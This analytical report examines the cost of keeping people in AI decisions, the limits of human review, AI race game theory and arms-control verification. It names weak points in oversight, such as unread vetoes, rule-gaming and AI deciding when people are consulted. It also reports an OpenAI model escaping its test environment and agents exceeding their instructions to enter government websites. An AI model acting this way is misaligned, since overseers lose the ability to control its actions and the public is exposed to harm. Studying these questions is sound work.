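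Weaker overseers may well be able to supervise stronger systems on some tasks but not others. A superintelligence that designed a bridge might have to give calculations that an ordinary program could check, while one that advised a president on whether to trust a rival country could offer only an argument. People could then keep control of bridge design without knowing whether they still controlled foreign policy.

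## What it costs to keep people in the decision

Even when people can check an AI system's work, checking takes time. Schulman expected this delay to create pressure to drop the rule that AI must ask before consequential actions. If companies that keep such a rule lose to those that drop it, the result could be gradual disempowerment. But a rule that slows a company by 2% is unlikely to ruin it, so the risk depends largely on how long the delay is.

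### How much speed a company gives up

Suppose people keep a share h of a job, measured by the time it took before AI, and AI does the rest s times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits how much extra processors can help. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, a company that leaves 5% of the job to people finishes about 17 times faster than before, and one that leaves 1% finishes about 50 times faster. The first company could never finish more than 20 times faster, however fast AI became.

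If people do a share h of the work and AI works s times as fast as they do, a rival that used no people would be 1 + h(s − 1) times as fast, so the disadvantage of keeping people grows as AI gets faster.

| AI's speed | Speed-up with 5% human | Rival's lead | Speed-up with 1% human | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 times | 1.5 times | 9.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 100 times | 17 times | 6 times | 50 times | 2 times |
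| 1,000 times | 20 times | 51 times | 91 times | 11 times |

The formula leaves out the mistakes that people catch. Suppose a job once took 100 days. At the middle speed in the table, it now takes about six days if people do 5% of the work and one day if they do none. If the fully automated version has a 5% chance of a mistake that takes another 100 days to fix, it also takes about six days on average. When mistakes are more common or take longer to fix, the company that keeps people is faster in the long run, provided they catch the mistakes.

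Customers may also prefer the slower company. A patient may want a doctor to look at the scan, and an insurer may refuse to cover a bridge that no engineer has approved.

Approval also holds up less work when tasks can be done in parallel. If a contract waits a day for a lawyer, the AI can draft other contracts in the meantime, and the firm can hire more lawyers if a queue builds up. Each contract takes longer, but the firm completes just as many. This doesn't help when each step depends on the last, as in research where the result of one experiment determines which to run next.

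### Whether approval makes the work better

A slower decision might be worth the wait if it were better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Most of them used older kinds of AI than today's chatbots, so the results are dated. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

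When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, much as an approval rule would require.

In one set of experiments, people advised by an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with its advice 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

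Newer studies show much the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because fewer than a tenth of the comparisons also tested the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this may reflect other features of those experiments. If dividing the work did cause the improvement, that would favour giving people the parts they are good at over having them approve everything.

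A person's contribution can shrink as machines improve, as it has in chess. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. They beat teams that included grandmasters, and the former world champion Garry Kasparov credited their win to their skill in managing their three computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person has little to add. Correspondence players are allowed to use computers, but nearly all games at the top level are draws. A person who had to approve each move a program made today would mostly waste time, and would probably lose games by overruling it.

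But these results concern performance, and people also approve an AI's decisions in order to keep control of it. The experiments, like chess, had a fixed measure of success, and did not test whether a person would stop an AI that was pursuing the wrong aim. Losing four points of accuracy on hotel reviews might be worth it to guard against a wrong aim, but only if the person would notice one.

### When the approver cannot do the job

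Governments have often assumed that human reviewers would notice an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies that call for this oversight and found that people are generally unable to do what the policies require. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe. An agency can adopt a doubtful system because an official will review its decisions, and then blame the official when something goes wrong.

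Workload is part of the problem. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). An official with 200 benefit claims to review in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The official can agree with the computer in seconds but has to write down a reason to disagree.

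Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. The agency could gather some of this evidence by slipping known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. If they catch one in ten, their approval delays decisions while adding very little control.

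This would take longer at the start but might save time afterwards, because an agency that found its reviewers useless could stop paying for the reviews and look for something better. Green wrote about government algorithms before today's AI agents existed, but the argument probably applies more strongly to a system that can give persuasive reasons for its own recommendation.

### The pace inside AI companies

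AI companies use more AI in their own work than almost anyone, so they are a good place to look for the drawbacks of requiring human approval. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. By September it was over 90%, according to a stock market filing quoted by The Straits Times. In April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that its models wrote or co-wrote a share of its code similar to Anthropic's May figure, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

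Writing code is only part of the job, and measures that cover more of the job show smaller gains. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the models themselves are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

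METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up.

Amdahl's law may explain part of the gap between eight times the code and twice the progress. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, it limits how much code faster coding can add. If the other work took half of everyone's time, output could at most double. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that AI has also sped up a lot of the other work, or that much of the new code has little value.

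Experiments also slow AI research, because they have to wait for chips. Suppose that human approval originally took 10% of a company's research time and waiting for experiments to run took 40%, and that AI does everything else 100 times faster. The company then works about twice as fast as before. If AI handled the approvals too, the company would work about two and a half times as fast as before. A rival that dropped human approval would therefore be about 25% faster than a company that kept it, while the simple formula, which leaves out the wait for experiments, would make the rival 11 times as fast.

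This protection could disappear if AI made experiments faster or reduced the number needed. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company already has Claude review every proposed change to its code. It calculates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers missed and that later caused failures of its website, but would have missed the rest.

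Anthropic's staff still choose which problems to work on. The company tested Claude on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude judged that Anthropic's best model suggested a better next step than the researcher's 64% of the time. Because the test included only moments when the researcher did badly, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment overall, but the figure had risen from 51% five months earlier.

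Speed may also reduce people's understanding of their own work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." People who approve work they no longer follow have the same problem as Green's officials, even though these people are experts and use the system by choice.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing to investors as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger to their business in such a filing, so the claim is weak evidence of what would happen without it, though better evidence of how Anthropic sees its position.

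### Acne cream in Utah

Utah is testing a way to gradually relax the requirement for a doctor's approval. In October 2026, the state let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with prices starting at $4.99 a month. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state added two other pilots at about the same time, for prescription refills and for pelvic floor therapy.

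At first, the doctor can stop bad prescriptions before patients get them. Later, the doctor can only correct them afterward, and eventually will never see most of them. This is reasonable for acne cream, since a patient who gets a rash can usually stop using it.

The reviews also provide evidence about the AI, although 500 patients are too few to reveal rare dangers. If none of them had a serious problem, the state could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of similar patients would. That could still mean almost 600 serious problems among 100,000 patients. The true number is likely to be far lower for a cream, but the same test would not be enough for a heart drug.

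The state keeps control of the pilot even as doctors see fewer cases. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla, the pilot lasts 12 months. Nolla cannot offer services outside its approved proposal, and all parties must sign any change to it. The company is also fully responsible for monitoring the system, and its terms of service may not limit its liability for harm that the AI's decisions cause.

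The time limit may be the most useful of these terms, because the pilot would end unless officials renewed it. The banks in the earlier example, by contrast, could go on using AI for thirty years without anyone deciding that they should. Officials may still renew the pilot without much thought, especially if clinics have come to depend on it.

### A school in Minab

A mistake in approving a military target can do far more harm than a mistake in approving a prescription for acne cream. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language account of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that at least 123 children died. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted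 157 deaths in all and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

AI's role in the strike is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the American military's AI-assisted targeting system, had recommended the school as a target. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision, but he was not describing published findings. The Pentagon began an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and had not released the results by late November.

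*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises what officials told Bloomberg about the unreleased review of the strike. The headline mentions only AI, but the reported causes were old intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The cuts had affected an office that works to protect civilians, and the military used AI for work that had once taken analysts hours.

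If Petraeus is right, people approved the strike and their approval didn't help. Given Green's review, we would expect this when people have little time and few ways to check. Newsweek reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work of approving them, each team would have had about 29 minutes per target.

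It is less clear that the military needed to accept so little time for checking. Two hours of checking for each of 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, which 250 analysts could do in one eight-hour shift. A school doesn't move, so analysts could also have checked the site before the war started. The formula exaggerates how much approval slows decisions in a case like this, because people can check many targets in parallel and in advance. They would have less choice about how long to spend checking a missile launcher that was about to move.

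The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting rules and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. A program that compares a target with recent satellite images might well have caught an outdated record. But if commanders use the time it saves to approve more targets, they could have no more time for each one than before.

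### Cheaper forms of approval

People can keep some control over all of an AI's decisions by checking only some of them. Suppose that AI does a company's work 100 times as fast as before, and that checking every decision would add 5% of the time the work originally took. With full checking, the company would work about 17 times as fast as before. If people instead checked one decision in a hundred, it would work about 95 times as fast, and a rival with no people at all would be only about 5% faster. The difficulty is choosing which decisions to check, and people give up different kinds of control depending on how they choose.

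People could approve rules instead of individual cases. A bank's directors, for example, might decide how much risk the bank takes and which facts the AI may consider, without ever seeing a loan application. This gives them control over the loans as a whole, but little over decisions about unusual applicants, for whom a sensible rule may work badly. They also have to understand the rule, and an AI could follow it exactly while defeating its purpose.

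Reviewing a random sample works well for finding common mistakes. If an AI gets 1% of its cases wrong, a person who examines 300 of them has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. The chance is nearly the same whether the AI handled 30,000 cases or 30 million, so a large company doesn't need to review more cases than a small one. The person cannot undo the harm in the cases nobody looked at, and will probably miss a disaster that happens once in a million cases. The AI also must not be able to tell which cases the person will see.

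With a veto, the AI announces what it plans to do and goes ahead unless someone objects within, say, a day. People spend time only on the plans that worry them, and the AI can do other work while it waits. They can formally block any plan, as they could if they had to approve each one, but they may have much less power in practice because a plan that nobody reads goes ahead, whereas an approval rule would stop it. A company could help by limiting how many plans the AI may announce in a day. The system also has to stop when someone tells it to. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) reports that Microsoft is drafting a code that would prohibit its AI from resisting interruption.

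People could also require AI to get their approval only for actions that nobody can undo. An AI could then rearrange a warehouse without permission but not demolish it. This rule would have kept people closely involved in choosing targets at Minab while letting them leave most acne prescriptions to AI. It is a small burden for most businesses, which make few permanent decisions, and it protects people's ability to change their minds about everything else. But someone has to decide which actions are permanent, and if the AI does, it also controls when people are consulted.

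Many reversible steps can also add up to something that people can't reverse, as the banks' loans did. To prevent this, a regulator could treat letting go of a bank's last human loan experts as a permanent action, and require the bank to get approval first.

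## Whether rival companies and states can hold to common limits

A company that keeps people involved in its decisions loses less if its rivals do too. If every bank needs a person to approve large loans, the delay puts none of them behind the others. The same goes for developing AI more slowly, so a lot depends on whether competitors can agree on limits and keep to them.

### Two kinds of agreement

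Competitors could agree to limit how capable AI becomes, as OpenAI proposes and as the United States and China do in *AI 2040*. Or they could set no such limit but agree that only people may make certain decisions, such as whether to order a nuclear strike or train an AI system's successor.

An agreement to keep certain decisions in human hands lets AI keep advancing and requires nobody to be enhanced, whereas a limit on capability halts progress once AI reaches it. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a small precedent for such an agreement in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists among the company's goals "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop."

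A promise not to hand decisions to AI may be harder to verify than a limit on AI capability. Breaking a capability limit takes chips, electricity and months of training, all of which leave traces, while handing a decision to AI may only require a change of software. The officer who used to decide can sit at the same desk and press the same button, so an inspector watching can't tell whether the officer judged the AI's recommendation or just accepted it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

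However, rivals have little reason to break some of these promises. A state whose submarines would survive an attack gains little by letting AI order a nuclear strike a few minutes sooner. But it might gain a lot by letting AI choose targets for thousands of drones or run its AI research. The easiest promises to keep therefore cover rare decisions that can wait, while gradual disempowerment comes mainly from frequent decisions that rivals want to make quickly.

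### Why rivals skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care whose AI works, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

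Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

s = μ / (e × n),

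or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take less care when there are more of them and when they dislike each other more. They take more care when μ is large, because skill then does more than recklessness to decide who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that teams can differ in capability by up to twice as much as in safety:

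| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

When everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team, so a team that is barely ahead takes large risks. There are exceptions to both patterns. If skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take big risks and they rarely beat a large field. Making capabilities public can also be safer than keeping them private when enmity is low and skill matters little.

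Publishing perplexity scores, as OpenAI did, could make an unrestricted race more dangerous, which seems to count against the decision. But the teams in the race model cannot make agreements. Companies that had agreed on a limit would need this kind of information to check on one another, so publishing the scores could also make an agreement easier to keep.

The model also partly supports racing. Since a bigger lead makes the winner more careful, a country might try to get far ahead and then use part of its lead to work on safety, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended to the United States in 2024. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes that China would neither attack nor catch up and that an American government would use its lead for safety. The country left behind may also become more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised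 AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind made development less safe in an experiment with human participants.

### When holding back pays

Two states, A and B, each choose whether to race. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains nothing. Each gains 6 if both hold back and 5 if both race. If either or both race, each state also has an expected loss of X, because AI might escape everyone's control. The table gives A's result first.

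| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | −X, 10 − X |
| **A races** | 10 − X, −X | 5 − X, 5 − X |

If B holds back, A does better by racing as long as X is below 4. If B races, A loses X whatever it does, but gains 5 by racing too. So when X is below 4, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be better off if both held back.

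Above 4, neither state gains by breaking an agreement to hold back. But neither wants to be the only one holding back, so a race can also continue indefinitely. Each state's choice now depends on how much it trusts the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A should hold back when

q > 5 / (1 + X).

A has to be more than 83% sure that B won't race when X = 5, more than 50% sure when X = 9, and more than 25% sure when X = 19. Greater fear of AI therefore reduces how much trust the states need, although it doesn't end the race by itself, and both states have to feel it. If A thinks X is 10 and B thinks it is 2, B will race, and A's best reply is to race too.

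Inspections help even when X is small. Suppose inspectors detect cheating with probability d, early enough for the other state to catch up. Cheating is then worth 10 − 5d − X on average, and mutual restraint is stable when X is above 4 − 5d. That threshold falls from 4 to 1 if inspectors detect cheating 60% of the time, and to zero if they detect it 80% of the time.

A penalty that falls only on the racer is a stronger deterrent than a danger both states share. If the racer loses more than 5 in addition to X, holding back is the better choice whatever the other side does. A government can impose such a penalty on companies, but nobody can easily impose one on the United States or China.

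The gain from racing alone may also be smaller than 10. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, but argue that those supporters may overestimate the prize and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If the gain from racing alone were 8, for instance because spies soon copied the winner's work, the threshold for X would fall from 4 to 2.

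### A moratorium in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed version of this game to ask when a state would pause the development of superintelligence for selfish reasons. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so its safety level s is 0.85, while a state that pauses has an s of 1. A state's expected payoff is

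P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

Here s′ is the rival's safety level, and W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything. C is the harm from losing control of AI, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The chance of winning depends on which state is ahead, whether each one races, and how uncertain the technology is.

The outcomes depend mainly on C. For two enemies who are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas give these ranges:

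| Outcome | Evenly matched states | A leader who wins 88% of the time if both take equal care |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| The leader pauses and the other races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Greater uncertainty about the technology makes pausing more attractive, because a state that cuts corners is less sure of winning. If the uncertainty doubles, evenly matched states need trust only when C is between about 0.8 and 2.2. Above 2.2, both pause.

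Many people would say human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning is good, but governments act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perception is growing. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This evidence is weak, because voters' fears don't necessarily change policy, and the Trump administration has since made American dominance in AI its aim. Their paper also concludes that competition still dominates.

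In these formulas, if two states both pause, one of them still wins, and its AI is certain to be safe. That describes a delay that makes superintelligence safe, but it fits a lasting ban less well, because nobody would win under a ban. The game also treats each country as a single player, although a president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the country's long-term interest. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would leave less room for a pause. Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a prohibition, co-wrote the paper.

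### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. The company had originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

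Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

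In the two-state game, holding back only if the other state does is a sensible strategy once X is above 4. But Anthropic's version requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If all the companies adopted the same policy and none could show the others that it was being careful, they could all go ahead even though each would prefer to hold back. The policy also does not commit Anthropic to delaying when rivals are close together and one of them is careless, which may be the most dangerous case.

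Anthropic (2026) says its earlier policy influenced others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. But Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade rivals and governments to act, and it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. More thorough laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. An agreement that ties its limits to such thresholds would have the same problem.

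OpenAI, by contrast, slowed down without an agreement. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company did so in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, with its largest planned run of that kind still on hold. The company also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. A rival that skipped the monitoring would save that computing power.

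In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. It then delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had no common standard by which to judge whether its rivals were taking as much care.

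In the two-state game, a state never gains by holding back alone. OpenAI may have held back anyway because much of the danger was to itself, since a company whose agents break into government websites can expect lawsuits and worried customers. If so, the pause shows that companies will stop for dangers that would hurt them directly, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop for dangers they share with everybody else.

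Even discussing a joint slowdown carries a legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The worry is reasonable, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly may also be protecting themselves from competition. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. A law that set the pace would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another.

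### What governments did in 2026

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still help governments form a common view of how dangerous AI is, but the agreement cannot assure the United States or China that the other is holding back.

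Two weeks later, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, though he has no power to make them do it. Altman had already told the Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI, Constantin reports. OpenAI published its proposals for such standards that month, after talks between the United States and China (Curi (2026), in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*). The proposals include common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents.

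The two countries were also quarrelling over copying. On 8 September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters reported that in July Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. The dispute makes trust harder to build. But if Chinese models depend heavily on American ones, an American pause would slow them too, so the United States would risk less by pausing than it fears.

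Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American-linked actors had constructed and promoted almost the whole story of such a race. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a government set on winning would be unlikely to do. Against this view, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. China's public restraint is weak evidence that it isn't racing, because a country racing in secret would also appear restrained. But if Americans wrongly assume that China is racing, they may race themselves and give China a reason to start.

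### What inspectors can check

An agreement to limit AI would rely mainly on monitoring large, expensive equipment, because buildings and chips provide better evidence of compliance than ideas and habits do.

| What inspectors want to know | What they could examine | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, electricity use | Spread the work over many small sites |
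| Who has the advanced chips | Factory records, a register of owners, spot checks | Smuggle chips or make them in secret |
| What a training run is for | Logs, saved copies of the model | Train on chips outside the register |
| Whether someone has found a cheaper method | Publications, interviews with researchers | Keep the discovery secret |
| Whether people still make a decision | Approval records, staffing, drills | Have people sign whatever AI recommends |

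States can already locate the largest data centres fairly well without each other's help. Tracking the best chips is practical because few factories can make them, but states would need a treaty to open their records. Training runs are harder to check. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. The developer would then give a record of the training to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched. No treaty uses such a system yet, and it would reveal nothing about chips that inspectors didn't know existed.

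Even a well-enforced limit on chips would weaken over time, because inspectors have no reliable way to find better algorithms. Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Under *AI 2040*'s "verified slowdown", companies would disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, according to Axios' *First look*. This would help, but a company would be giving away its most valuable research, and a state would be helping its rival catch up.

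Promises to leave certain decisions to people are easier to check within a country than between countries. A regulator can enter a bank, question its staff and test them with planted errors. A state is unlikely to let a rival do this in its military command centres. A government could therefore enforce such a rule on its own companies, but it would have trouble showing another government that its army was following the same rule.

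### What arms control suggests

History supports those who doubt that rivals can hold to common limits. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union refused, and both countries built tens of thousands of warheads. AI has far more commercial uses than nuclear weapons, so limits on it would cost more, and more groups could break them. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build AI with general human-level abilities, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The least cautious group could decide the outcome for everyone. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials who fear falling behind may "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control."

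Supporters of limits reply that enemies have often made useful agreements without trusting each other or being able to check everything. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, most of which they could detect from far away. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers instead of missiles, partly because satellites could photograph the silos. States could similarly start by limiting chips and large data centres, even if their real concern is what AI can do.

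Agreements of this kind can also last long enough to be useful. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their bases. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Thirty-two years would be more than enough for a delay until 2040, but not for a permanent limit.

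The comparison with nuclear arms control is weakest on how much a state could gain by cheating. Each superpower had thousands of warheads, so hiding ten more would have changed very little. If a small secret lead in AI allowed one state to disarm the other, inspectors would have to catch nearly every violation. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts even superintelligence could easily overcome the measures states would take to protect their nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, an agreement could survive some cheating.

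Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other efforts fail. It requires little inspection, because a state has its own reasons to use a method that keeps AI under its control. It would also let AI progress continue. But it would not stop two rivals from handing decision after decision to perfectly obedient AI if each feared that the other would do so first.

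## Whether ownership and law can keep people in charge

If AI does nearly all the work and obeys its owners, people might stay in charge as owners, voters and holders of legal rights. Many people already direct resources without working. A retired landlord decides who rents a house, and shareholders elect the directors of companies they don't work for. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and Norwegian politicians barred it from owning shares in tobacco producers.

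The law can also reserve positions for people. The American Constitution requires the president to be a natural-born citizen aged at least 35, which rules out any AI, and every British company needs at least one human director. A country could extend such rules to judges, generals and landowners. The hope is that people would keep making the important decisions because only they would have the legal right to.

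### What happens to wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do any job, given enough computing power. It calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and doing science may be examples. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, is supplementary. As computing power grows, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary jobs that are not worth the computing power needed to automate them.

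An employer would then pay a worker no more than the cost of replacing them. If replacing a worker takes α units of computing power, and one more unit adds A to the economy's output, the wage is at most

W = A × α.

Suppose it takes 10 units of computing power to replace an accountant, and each unit is worth $8,000 a year. The accountant can then earn at most $80,000 a year. When the economy has a thousand times as much computing power, it produces roughly a thousand times as much, but the limit on the accountant's pay stays the same. In a version of the model where AI also does research, better technology raises wages too, but output grows faster.

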